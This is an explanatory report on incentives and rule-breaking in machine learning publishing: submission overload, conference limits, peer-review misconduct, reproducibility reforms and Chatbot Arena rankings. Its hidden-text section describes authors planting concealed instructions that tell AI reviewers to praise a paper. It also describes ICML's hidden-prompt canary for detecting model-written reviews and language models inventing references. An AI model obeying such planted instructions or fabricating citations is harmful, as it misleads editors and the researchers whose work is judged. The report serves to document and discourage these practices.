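If each of those reviewers had submitted one more paper, ICLR would have received about 37,600 papers, and the average load would have risen from 4.2 reviews to 8.1. If the organizers had still accepted 5,355 papers, the acceptance rate would have fallen to 14 percent, and authors as a group would have gained nothing for the extra work. If the organizers had kept the rate at 27 percent, everyone would have had a longer CV, and employers comparing candidates would have learned little from the added length. Either way, no single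 author could have saved much reviewing by not submitting the extra paper. This closely resembles the grant applications in the LessWrong example of a trap, except that an extra paper may contain something useful.

Reciprocal reviewing requires people who submit papers to do part of the reviewing. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, anyone with three or more papers must review at least six, and every submission needs an author who will review at least three, unless none of its authors is qualified. These rules cover most of the reviewing work. However, a professor with 20 papers creates a need for about 78 reviews and can meet the rules by writing six if none of the co-authors is qualified to review.

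In May 2026, submissions to ACL Rolling Review rose unexpectedly. It had 62 percent more papers than in January, but only 23 percent more reviewers and nine more area chairs. Its editors lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave authors with several submissions more papers to review. They apologized for announcing these changes late and offered to waive the usual penalty for authors who withdrew. They called the overload a "luxury problem" and considered most of the submissions honest research.

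Experienced people are scarcer than reviewers in general. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* reports that submissions to ICLR rose by 60 percent between 2024 and 2025 while its list of reviewers doubled. But the number of papers per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1, and at NeurIPS it rose from 11.2 to 13.0. These figures come from lists of names, so they do not show how much work anyone did.

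Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, use a simple model to show how an overload could feed itself. Authors choose between papers designed to please reviewers and riskier exploratory work. Reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and going by surface signs. If x is the share of authors who write to please and y is the share of superficial reviews, then

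- the advantage to an author of writing to please is α + βy;
- the advantage to a reviewer of being superficial is γ + κx.

Here α and γ are negative, so neither habit is beneficial while the other is rare. Authors gain by writing to please once the share of superficial reviews, y, exceeds −α/β, and reviewers gain by being superficial once the share of authors who write to please, x, exceeds −γ/κ. With the made-up values α = −1, β = 4, γ = −1 and κ = 2, the thresholds are a quarter of reviews and half of authors.

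Exploratory work and careful reviewing support each other when the field is below both thresholds. Above both, an author who returns to exploratory work alone will lose out, as will a reviewer who alone takes more care. A temporary push, such as paying for careful reviews for a few years, could have a lasting effect if it brought the field back below the thresholds. Liu and colleagues use illustrative numbers and do not claim that any conference has passed both thresholds.

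### ICLR's limits on submissions

ICLR introduced two limits for 2027. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and each author may appear on only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer is someone who has published at least once at a major AI conference or journal. The organizers warned that they would reject excess papers at random until everyone was within the limits.

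In September 2026, the ICLR program chairs explained that reviewing needs experts, and that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough of them. About 20 percent of the submissions to ICLR 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The organizers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee, though the chairs said many were excellent. About 40 percent of the submissions without a qualified reviewer had authors who had submitted several such papers.

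The 20-paper limit affects far fewer people. Under 0.2 percent of authors exceeded it in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs consider 20 too many and find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to that number of papers. They did not set a lower limit because junior researchers often cannot control which papers the head of their laboratory wants to be on, and a strict limit at short notice could have put them at risk. A main purpose of the limit is to protect the other rule by preventing one senior researcher from adding their name to any number of newcomers' papers.

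The chairs admit that this can still happen on a smaller scale. A newcomer with three papers now needs a qualified co-author for two of them, which gives established researchers something to offer. The chairs say they are looking for such gift authorships, in which someone signs a paper without contributing to it, and ask people to report them. They also accept that the limits will hurt some deserving people, such as researchers from other fields and students whose good papers were rejected by poor reviewers the year before.

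### Whether limits reduce the number of papers

Zhong argues that limiting submissions per author mostly changes whose names are on papers. He compares the authors who submitted the most papers to ICLR 2025. The first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, and the last author usually heads the laboratory.

| Papers submitted to ICLR 2025 | Top author | 25th author | 100th author |
|---|---|---|---|
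| As first author | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| As last author | 34 | 13 | 8 |
| In any position | 42 | 21 | 14 |

Very few people lead many papers. A professor with 42 submissions who faced a strict limit would probably take their name off the less important ones, and the students would submit them anyway. Zhong concedes that he has no direct evidence for this. If he is right, a limit may still make author lists more honest, though it would not save reviewers any work. The rule for newcomers encourages the opposite, because it rewards adding a name.

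Even if the newcomers' rule worked perfectly, it could not have reduced submissions to ICLR 2026 by much. About 40 percent of the 3,900 papers without a qualified reviewer, or some 1,600, came from authors who submitted more than one paper. These made up 8 percent of all submissions, and the reduction would have been smaller than that because each of these authors could still have submitted one.

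Submissions to ICLR roughly doubled in the year the limits took effect, though they might have grown even more without the limits. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv, which hosts papers from many sciences, received a record 42,152 papers in October 2026 after it too limited submissions per author. Other organizers have still followed. The computer vision conference CVPR set a limit of 25 papers per author for 2027, and the journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) introduced yearly quotas. ACL's leaders are considering the association's first limits.

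Zhong would rather give authors a reason not to submit weak papers, since they can now send in unfinished work or repeatedly resubmit a rejected paper without penalty. He proposes points that researchers earn by reviewing and spend on privileges such as skipping a reviewing duty. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) opposes restrictions on who can submit and would change the reviewing instead. One author of each paper would rank short summaries of other papers, and only those that ranked well would get full reviews. The number of readers would then grow with the number of papers.

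### Competition, new researchers and AI tools

Submissions can rise without fiercer competition, since twice as many researchers working at the same pace would produce twice as many papers. The ICLR chairs write that much of the growth came before AI tools were good enough to matter, and they attribute the strain mainly to newcomers. Zhong's table supports their account. The hundredth most active first author submitted only three papers, so a small group writing faster cannot explain the total.

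New researchers should eventually add reviewers as well as papers. *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation in which AI agents play the researchers, separates the effect of a growing population from that of resubmission. When the population grew but nobody resubmitted rejected papers, the load per reviewer after ten years was 2.07 reviews, close to the 2.25 of the starting case. When authors could also resubmit, resubmitted papers made up 61 percent of submissions in the tenth year. Real researchers may behave differently, but resubmitted papers do need reviews and bring no new reviewers.

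AI tools have probably increased submissions a lot since 2025. Submissions to NeurIPS grew by about 18 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, whereas submissions to ICLR grew by 60 percent in 2025, 68 percent in 2026 and more than 100 percent in 2027. Comparing different conferences is imperfect, but the acceleration is large, and it came as AI systems became able to produce documents that look like research papers. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) reports ICLR submissions in which the results were labelled as placeholders to be replaced before submission, although this does not establish that AI wrote them.

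The ICLR chairs report that conference organizers blame much of the recent rise on papers from teams with no qualified reviewer. ICLR received about 7,900 more papers in 2026 than in 2025, and about 3,900 of the 2026 papers came from such teams. Even if all of those were part of the increase, they would explain only half of it. The other half came from teams with at least one published researcher.

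The effects of competition and AI tools are hard to separate in those teams, because the tools make a paper less work to write and the job market gives people a reason to write it. The chairs say that established researchers also feel pressure to use AI to publish more as jobs in universities and industry become harder to get. Without the career reward for publishing, researchers might have used the time they saved as free time instead of submitting more papers. Xue expects that reward to shrink. He told Hou that a few publications used to show at least a certain level of competence, but that with AI someone can now get a paper published without understanding the field, and that professors and company recruiters have noticed.

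## Rule-breaking in peer review at machine learning conferences

Giving a rival method too little tuning usually breaks no rule, but other shortcuts break conference rules for authors and reviewers. Language models have made several of these shortcuts much easier.

### Collusion rings

Reviewers at large conferences bid for papers by reading titles and abstracts without the authors' names and marking the ones they would like to review. Organizers assign papers partly based on these bids. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described how groups of authors, called collusion rings, exploit this. Members tell each other the titles of their submissions, hide their connections, bid on each other's papers and write glowing reviews. Some open extra accounts to improve their chances of being assigned those papers, or send threatening emails to reviewers outside the ring. That June, Times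 Higher Education reported that three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such practices, and that many more researchers had since contacted Littman about them.

The number of people who collude is unclear. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) says only that "a small number of reviewers" have bid deceptively in past years. The program chairs can reject all of a colluder's papers, remove the person from the reviewing system, inform their university and other conferences, and impose sanctions at future conferences. The accused may reply, but the chairs' decision is final. ICML's chairs threatened a wider penalty. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned that after collusion or similar abuse, every author of an offending paper could lose all their other submissions, including a group leader who knew nothing about it.

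Anonymous reviewing makes collusion harder, but ICLR 2026 lost that protection. According to ICLR, someone exploited a flaw in the submission website and published the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large part of the submissions. The organizers immediately received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organizers restored all scores to what they had been before authors replied to their reviews, and assigned new area chairs. They also banned the members of the ICLR community who had taken part, and rejected their papers. Many of the cases came from outsiders, so the episode is poor evidence of how many researchers would collude if they could.

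### Hidden text

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 papers, most of them in computer science, from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025). The instructions told language models to review the paper favorably, and were written in white or tiny text that a person would overlook but a model would read. The trick works only on reviewers who give the paper to a model, which many conferences forbade.

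*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) counts 18 such papers and treats the practice as a new form of research misconduct. One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the text as a test of whether reviewers were obeying the rules. That defense is weak because a test needs only a harmless telltale phrase, not a request for praise. ICML's 2025 statement, quoted in Willison (2025), compares the authors to people who offer a reviewer a bribe, and who are guilty even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it.

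Authors can also sway an AI reviewer without hiding anything. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite papers without changing the research, and scores from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average. ICML and the main track of NeurIPS let authors use AI to help with writing, so this does not necessarily break their rules.

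### Invented references

Language models sometimes make up references, and some authors submit them unchecked. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the start-up GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found invented or garbled references in at least 53. Each paper had at least three reviewers. The NeurIPS board replied that incorrect references in 1.1 percent of papers did not necessarily invalidate their content, since an author might only have asked a model to format a citation.

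In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2026) objects that this reply signals tolerance for made-up evidence. Jessica also describes a friend who, rushing to meet a deadline, asked a model to tidy a correct list of references. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as a coauthor alongside famous researchers. The friend's mistake was innocent, but a quick check would have caught the fake paper, and people in a race are likely to skip such checks.

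Other conferences were stricter. ICLR 2026 used software to compare references with databases and the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance over titles that authors had translated into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper. The organizers then rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, subject to appeal. In its final checks, ACL found nonexistent references in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026, and rejected them. Their authors had to resubmit in the normal way. Under the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, invented references also violate the conference's code of conduct.

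### Machine-written reviews at ICLR

In November 2025, people complained that language models had written many of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Software from Pangram, an AI-detection company, classified 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21 percent) as AI-generated. Most of these did not automatically break the rules, because ICLR let reviewers use a language model if they disclosed it and took responsibility for what the review said.

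ICLR threatened to reject the papers of reviewers who had posted false claims or invented references. It used detectors only to tell area chairs where to look, and only if two detectors agreed that a review was entirely machine-written. The organizers later wrote that they would remove from the pool reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews, but did not say how many. Removal does little to punish reviewers who want more time for their own papers.

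Baumann and colleagues looked at about 8,000 papers that had both human-written and machine-written reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average score from human-written reviews about 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for machine-written reviews. This suggests that the machine-written reviews were less useful, but area chairs knew which reviews the detectors had flagged and may have given them less weight.

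### The ICML 2026 rejections

ICML tried to avoid such disputes with two rules for reviewers. One banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Reviewers stated a preference, and nobody who strongly preferred the looser rule had to work under the ban. Each paper also listed one of its authors as a reciprocal reviewer.

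*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers checked whether reviewers had broken a ban on using language models. They hid instructions in each paper telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. They estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, and a person also examined every flagged review.

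The check caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use a language model. Of these, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they were responsible for, about 2 percent of all submissions. The penalty therefore also affected coauthors who may not have known how a colleague was reviewing. The organizers deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

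The check mainly catches reviewers who upload a paper and paste in the model's answer. It was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period, and reviewers who knew about it could easily get around it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that in an anonymous survey afterward, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Under the looser rule, 36.5 percent admitted at least one forbidden use, such as having a model identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The survey excluded the people ICML had caught, and award-winning reviewers were overrepresented. Adjusting for the awards barely changed the results, but rule-breakers may have been less willing to answer.

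NeurIPS also used hidden instructions in 2026, and drew objections. One reviewer, Sören Auer, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He argued that setting a trap on the presumption of bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who oversaw scientific integrity at ICML, said that researchers there had overwhelmingly supported the method because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI tools.

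### Whether the ban changed decisions

ICML also ran an experiment on the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted the looser rule, moving a random tenth of them to the ban. It accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the rest, a difference well within chance. Average scores were almost identical, at 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7 percent longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, perhaps partly because of their length.

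A second test compared reviewers whom the organizers had randomly assigned to one rule or the other. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

These results are better evidence about the effect of the rules than about the effect of machine-written reviews. In the second test, Pangram classified 48 percent of reviews under the ban as human-written and 35 percent under the looser rule, so the ban changed the writing of only about one review in eight. If heavy use of a language model had raised each of those scores by half a point, the average would have moved by about 0.06 points, too little for the experiment to detect. The rules affected lighter uses, such as polishing text, more. Among survey respondents, 91.5 percent of reviewers under the looser rule had used a model in some way. The experiment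 is therefore fairly good evidence that light use has little effect on scores.

### AI-written position papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. In 2026 its chairs required people to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. On June 2 they announced that they would reject 178 of 969 submissions (18.4 percent) without review. They asked for earlier versions of another 123 as proof that the ideas came before the AI text.

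The chairs relied mainly on Pangram. They split each paper into passages of about 100 words and counted the share that Pangram classified as AI-generated. They rejected papers as follows:

- 77 papers because the share was at least 90 percent;
- 79 because it was at least 80 percent and there was other evidence, such as another rejected paper by one of the authors;
- 22 because it was at least 50 percent and the authors had denied using AI or had not answered the question.

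Asleep-Requirement13, a Reddit user whose paper was rejected, complained about the method in *NeurIPS used uncalibrated AI detector for desk rejections*. The detector, Pangram, gave 28 percent of papers the maximum score when it used its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, but only about 2 percent when it used shorter passages. The chairs chose the shorter passages to avoid overstating the use of AI.

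False alarms on purely human writing seem rare. NeurIPS (2026) cites audits that found a rate below 0.1 percent, or about one paper in a track of this size. None of 159 papers published at a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, had even half its text flagged. There is less evidence about human writing edited by AI. Pangram did not flag light editing in the chairs' tests, but those tests used passages from only ten papers.

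Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, worries about a different mistake, which is to reject people who had their own ideas and let AI write them up. Let b be the share of authors who let AI do most of the thinking and writing, and c the share who have their own ideas but let AI write. A good detector flags nearly everyone in both groups and almost nobody else, so the chance that a flagged author belongs to the first group is

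b / (b + c).

With b at 40 percent and c at 20 percent, the chance that a flagged paper is poor is two-thirds. If rejecting a sound paper is twice as bad as letting a poor one through, the organizers should reject flagged papers only when that chance is above two-thirds, so this case is borderline. If c is 25 percent, the chance falls to 62 percent and a flag alone is not enough to justify rejection. These shares are guesses, and nobody knows the real ones. Jessica still thinks that a flood of questionable papers is now a bigger threat than discouraging people from writing with AI. The NeurIPS chairs had also banned AI writing regardless of who had the ideas, so authors in both groups broke the rule.

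### How common it is, and why people do it

| Violation | Cases found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, July 2025 | 17 or 18 papers | unknown |
| Invented references, NeurIPS 2025 | at least 53 papers | about 1% of accepted papers |
| Language models used despite the ban, ICML 2026 | 795 reviews | 1.5% of reviews under the ban |
| AI-written position papers, NeurIPS 2026 | 178 papers | 18.4% of submissions |

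Proven violations are therefore uncommon, except among the position papers, where the proof depends on a detector. But conferences catch only some of the people who break the rules. ICML caught 506 reviewers, about 4.5 percent of those under the ban, while five times that share of survey respondents admitted breaking it.

A race for publications would explain much of this. Reviewing is unpaid and anonymous, so a reviewer who skimps on it gains time for their own papers and usually loses nothing. One survey respondent called reviewing "an unpaid tax on doing research". ICML, though, offered free registration to its best reviewers and could reject the papers of its worst. Most of the reviewers it caught breaking the rules had papers of their own at stake, but so did many who kept to the rules, so this doesn't show that ambition drove the rule-breaking.

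The survey respondents mostly blamed overload, lack of time and unclear rules. Confusion may well explain many violations of the looser rule, which allowed reviewers to polish text but did not say whether they could have a model check a proof. Confusion is a poor excuse for breaking a total ban, however. Overload is a more plausible explanation, but the race for prestige partly causes it, since each extra paper that researchers submit to improve their CVs needs about four reviews.

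The position track does not clearly point to rivalry either. Under its usual settings, Pangram flagged at least 90 percent of the text as AI-generated in 43 percent of position papers, compared with 9 percent of papers in the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations. Researchers in both tracks want publications, but a position paper usually needs no experiments, so a language model can do more of the work. That may explain the difference better than ambition does.

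ICML's organizers could test these explanations with records they already have. If the race causes the violations, reviewers who have several papers under review or are about to look for a job should break the ban more often than equally busy reviewers with nothing to gain. If overload causes them, violations should rise with the number of papers a reviewer has to read, whether or not the reviewer has submitted any.

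## Checklists, new journals and new paper categories: attempts to change the rewards

Catching rule-breakers does not change what researchers gain by publishing. If those gains cause the race, changing them should change how researchers behave. Organizers in machine learning have tried this since 2019, mostly by asking for better evidence or accepting papers that set no record.

### The NeurIPS reproducibility program

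*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes three steps NeurIPS took in 2019 to make published results easier to check. Authors had to fill in a checklist about their methods. The conference expected, but did not require, accepted papers with new algorithms to come with published code. Volunteers also tried to reproduce some of the accepted papers.

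The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code in their final version rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4 percent in 2019. The conference's code policy was probably not the only cause, because ICML reached 67 percent in the same year and habits were probably changing anyway. NeurIPS had the higher share even though it only said that it expected code, whereas ICML had warned authors that it would consider code when choosing papers. Some company researchers had objected that their software was proprietary, but most company papers had code by the final version.

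Reviewers reported 5,298 times that a paper came with code, but they looked at the code in only 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315. Publishing code also takes much less work than spending weeks tuning a rival's method, and it does not correct an unfair comparison.

In the checklists for about 89 percent of submissions, authors said they had described how they ran their experiments, yet in 36 percent they said that error bars did not apply to their results. At least a quarter of submissions must therefore have reported experiments for which authors considered the margin of error irrelevant. Only 34 percent of reviewers found the answers useful. NeurIPS still requires a checklist but tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. This encourages honest answers, but it also means that authors can admit a weakness and leave it in place with little penalty.

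Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about one in eight of those accepted, and 84 of their reports went through review. Many of the volunteers were students who got a grade for the work because their professors had made it a final course project. Researchers gain little by rerunning someone else's experiment.

Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the program improved the quality of papers. They mainly measured whether authors followed the rules.

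### A journal that does not ask for records

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which opened for submissions in March 2022, goes further because it changes what earns a publication. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, editors ask whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. Reviewers cannot reject a paper because it sets no new state of the art or because its method is not novel enough. If a claim goes beyond the evidence, the authors can run more experiments or claim less. As Oh pointed out, correcting an overclaim takes no extra experiments.

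TMLR is growing but is still small next to the conferences. According to Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, it published 908 papers in 2024, up from 550 the year before. It received about 150 submissions a month, or 1,800 a year, roughly a twelfth of what NeurIPS received in 2025. It accepted 69 percent of the papers that went through full review, or 51 percent counting those that authors withdrew or editors rejected without full review. Submissions grew by about half in 2024, while the number of reviewers fell slightly, from 2,098 to 2,026. People who review for TMLR may now submit twice as many papers a year as everyone else, according to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*.

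TMLR has gained standing partly by bringing back a selective prize. Editors award certifications to papers they consider especially good, and since October 2025 researchers with certified papers have been able to apply to present them at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. NeurIPS (2026) is featuring 88 journal papers at its 2026 conference, 64 of them from TMLR. Authors can therefore still compete for rank, but TMLR also publishes sound papers that win no certification.

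It is not known whether TMLR papers are more reliable than conference papers. Authors who choose a journal with these criteria may be more careful to begin with, so a simple comparison could overstate the effect of the criteria. An audit could compare papers that the same authors published in TMLR and at conferences, checking how well they tuned their baselines and whether their claims matched their results.

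### What being first does to evidence

Leonid Tiokhin, who studies incentives in science, tested the effect of a priority race in an experiment reported in his dissertation and in a later article, *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*. He asked 260 students to guess which of two colors was more common in a grid of 25 hidden tiles. They could uncover tiles one at a time before guessing, and they earned 15 cents for each correct guess and lost 15 cents for each wrong one. Some students also competed against the recorded performance of an earlier participant, and earned nothing on a grid if that participant had already guessed it correctly.

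Students with a rival uncovered about five tiles per grid instead of nine, and answered correctly about 7 percentage points less often. In another version, they had to solve a sum to uncover each tile, so they could respond to a rival by working faster, but they showed no sign of doing so. They were playing for a few dollars, not for reputation, so the experiment is weak evidence about status. It does show that rewarding only the first correct answer can make people settle for less evidence, even when they have little to gain.

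Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) then simulated populations of scientists in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*. Each scientist has a usual sample size. A larger sample makes a study more likely to detect a real effect, but it takes longer to collect, so a rival may publish first. New scientists copy the sample sizes of successful ones, much as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. Over time, rewards for being first push the population towards small, unreliable studies.

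Two reforms reduced the damage. The journals *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have adopted scoop protection, which gives the runner-up a better reward. The other reform requires more work before each study, such as registering a plan in advance. Researchers usually consider such paperwork a waste, but it burdens someone who runs ten careless studies much more than someone who runs one careful study.

Scoop protection is not enough on its own. According to ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021), scoop protection leads some scientists to keep working on a question after others have published several results, so the community studies fewer questions. Scientists may also still prefer many small studies if new ones are easy to start and journals reward negative results generously.

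A simplified example, which is not the model's own formula, shows why those two conditions are dangerous together. A scientist spends c days setting up a study and s days collecting data. The effect is real, and the chance of detecting it is p = 1 − e^(−s/50). A positive result earns 1 and a negative one earns v, so the reward per day is

(p + v(1 − p)) / (c + s).

The table gives the amount of data that makes this as large as possible, with the resulting chance of detecting the effect.

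| Illustration | Negative results earn nothing (v = 0) | Negative results earn a quarter (v = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days to set up | 21 days of data, 34% | no data, 0% |
| 50 days to set up | 57 days of data, 68% | 35 days of data, 51% |

In the top right corner, where studies are quick to start and failure is rewarded, the best strategy is to collect no data and publish a stream of empty negative results. Even a modest reward is enough, because the scientist gets it without doing the work. AI tools that write code and text shorten set-up time, so in this illustration they move a researcher from the lower row towards the upper one.

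The example, like the model, assumes that a publication brings the same reward whatever the quality of the study. In *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, Tiokhin concludes that higher rewards for negative results will backfire without quality controls. He also reports that a reviewer found both main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions", which is a reasonable complaint about a simulation, although the outcome of the tile experiment was not built in. The assumption of equal rewards also fits some venues better than others. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan warn that faster journal decisions may encourage poor work, and TMLR is fast, with a median of 97 days to a decision on a conference-length paper. But its editors are supposed to reject claims that the evidence does not support, so if they do this well, a careless study should be rewarded less there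 than a careful one.

NeurIPS also has a limited form of scoop protection. For the 2026 conference, which had a deadline of May 6, reviewers were generally not supposed to reject a paper because of a comparison with work that appeared online after March 1. This gives authors less reason to rush in the last weeks in case a rival sets a new record, but it doesn't protect them from results published before March.

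### Negative results at NeurIPS

In 2026 NeurIPS asked authors to say what kind of contribution their paper made, and gave reviewers separate guidance for each kind. There were five:

- General, for most papers;
- Theory, for analyses and proofs;
- Use-Inspired, for work whose value lies in a real-world application;
- Concept & Feasibility, for risky ideas with only preliminary results;
- Negative Results, for papers that explain why something did not work.

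Infrastructure, meaning the software and systems that other researchers build on, did not get its own paper type. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) lists it only as a topic, so a paper about a useful tool would probably have been submitted as General and judged on originality and results as usual.

The new paper types partly address the "reject if not SOTA" rule. NeurIPS also told area chairs that new approaches cannot match the state of the art at first, and that unfashionable subjects often get unfair treatment. On its reviewing form, it tells reviewers that a paper evaluating existing methods can be as valuable as one proposing a new method. Under these rules, an author who carefully showed that an old recommender still beats the neural networks would have a better case than in 2018.

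NeurIPS said it expected to set a high bar for both negative results and early concepts, which is roughly the quality control that Tiokhin's work calls for. If reviewers set the bar too high, though, authors will keep presenting failures as small successes under General. The conference sent out its first decisions under this system in September 2026, so it is too early to know how authors have responded.

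### A year without papers

The most drastic proposal came from Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who suggested on Twitter in early 2020 that the whole field publish no papers for a year. According to VentureBeat, he told colleagues that this would allow "thinking" without "sprinting/hustling/spamming" toward deadlines. He argued that so many weak papers were being accepted that having papers no longer proved anything, which hurt people who did not already have a good position and many citations.

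Lipton had made a similar diagnosis in 2018 with Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley. They criticized papers that pass off speculation as explanation, fail to identify what caused an improvement, or use mathematics to impress. They blamed the field's rapid growth, a shortage of reviewers, and the difference between good scholarship and what succeeds at conferences in the short term. One remedy they suggested was for reviewers to check whether they were rewarding careful work by asking themselves if they would have accepted a paper had its authors done a worse job.

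The halt never happened, and submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled over the next five years. The people Lipton wanted to help had the most to lose by taking part. A professor with tenure loses little from a year without papers, but a doctoral student who stops alone may finish with one paper fewer than other applicants for the same job. The Chinese students who resented the appeal for slow research in 2026 made much the same point. The structural genomics groups could work slowly on proteins because their funders cared more about coverage than about being first.

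A halt that everyone observed would have solved that problem, but nobody had the authority to order one. Such a halt might also have achieved little, because researchers would have kept running experiments and, unless employers changed how they judged them, many would have submitted two years' worth of papers as soon as it ended. A single venue can pause, as TMLR did when it closed to new submissions for five weeks over the 2025 holidays, but authors can still write papers or submit them elsewhere.

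### Who controls the prize

Conferences can set standards that a group of well-meaning researchers cannot, because they control the publication slots that researchers compete for. At NeurIPS in 2019, the program chairs drafted the code policy and the conference's board approved it. They did not need thousands of authors to agree, and every author faced the same expectation, so nobody fell behind by meeting it. This avoids the problem Alexander described for a scientist who adopts stricter statistics on her own. ImageNet's organizers had similar power over Baidu, while Lipton could only post a suggestion.

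Submissions to NeurIPS rose by nearly 40 percent that year, though authors could have left in protest. Pineau and colleagues count this as an encouraging sign. Their reaction shows that organizers think about losing authors, who can send the same paper to ICML or ICLR a few months later. Demanding ten runs of every experiment and properly tuned baselines would take authors much more time and computing than asking for a link to their code, and no major conference has tested how many authors would still submit under such rules.

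The chairs also do not control who gets credit for being first. NeurIPS lets authors post a paper online before review, partly, it says, so that they can keep the date stamp. Banning early posting would slow the spread of useful results, and authors could still get a date stamp by posting online and skipping the conference.

A conference can decide what it takes to get a paper accepted, but the universities and companies that hire researchers decide what an accepted paper is worth, and many of them count papers. For example, several authors asked the editors of TMLR to get the journal into Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic publications. Cho and colleagues explain that without this, papers might not "count" at some institutions, including universities in South America and Europe. Scopus approved the journal in January 2025, nearly three years after it opened.

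## Chatbot Arena: the same kind of leaderboard with companies competing

Chatbot Arena is a website where the public ranks language models by voting on their answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and it is now a company called Arena. Like ImageNet and GLUE, it has academic founders and a public leaderboard, but the models near the top come from companies with products to sell.

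### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models without seeing their names. The visitor then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Counting wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each model i has a strength πᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

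πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Arena looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A beats B in 60 percent of votes and B beats C in two-thirds, strengths of 3, 2 and 1 fit these results. With those strengths, A would beat C 75 percent of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

The leaderboard shows strengths as scores, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model that is d points ahead of another should win this share of their votes:

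1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In the example, A is 70 points ahead of B and 191 ahead of C.

### From research project to company

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people have submitted more than 10 million comparisons. In September 2025 Arena began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of its users' feedback, and by June 2026 it was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to Reuters, and at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

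Arena sells services to the kind of company it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove bias. Arena also has a reason to avoid bias, since customers would have little use for a ranking that nobody trusted.

### Private testing

The most detailed criticism came before Arena had anything to sell. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 243 models from 42 developers, using records of about 2 million votes. Most of the team worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and so had an interest in the result. The others came from universities and a nonprofit institute.

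Arena's published records left out models that developers were testing before release. To find them, the team collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. Meta was testing 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, while Google was testing ten and Amazon seven. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for questions about images. Models can be wrong about who made them, and Meta may have stood out less when it was not preparing a release.

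Arena published scores only for models that became publicly available. A developer could test many variants, release the one that did best and never show the other scores.

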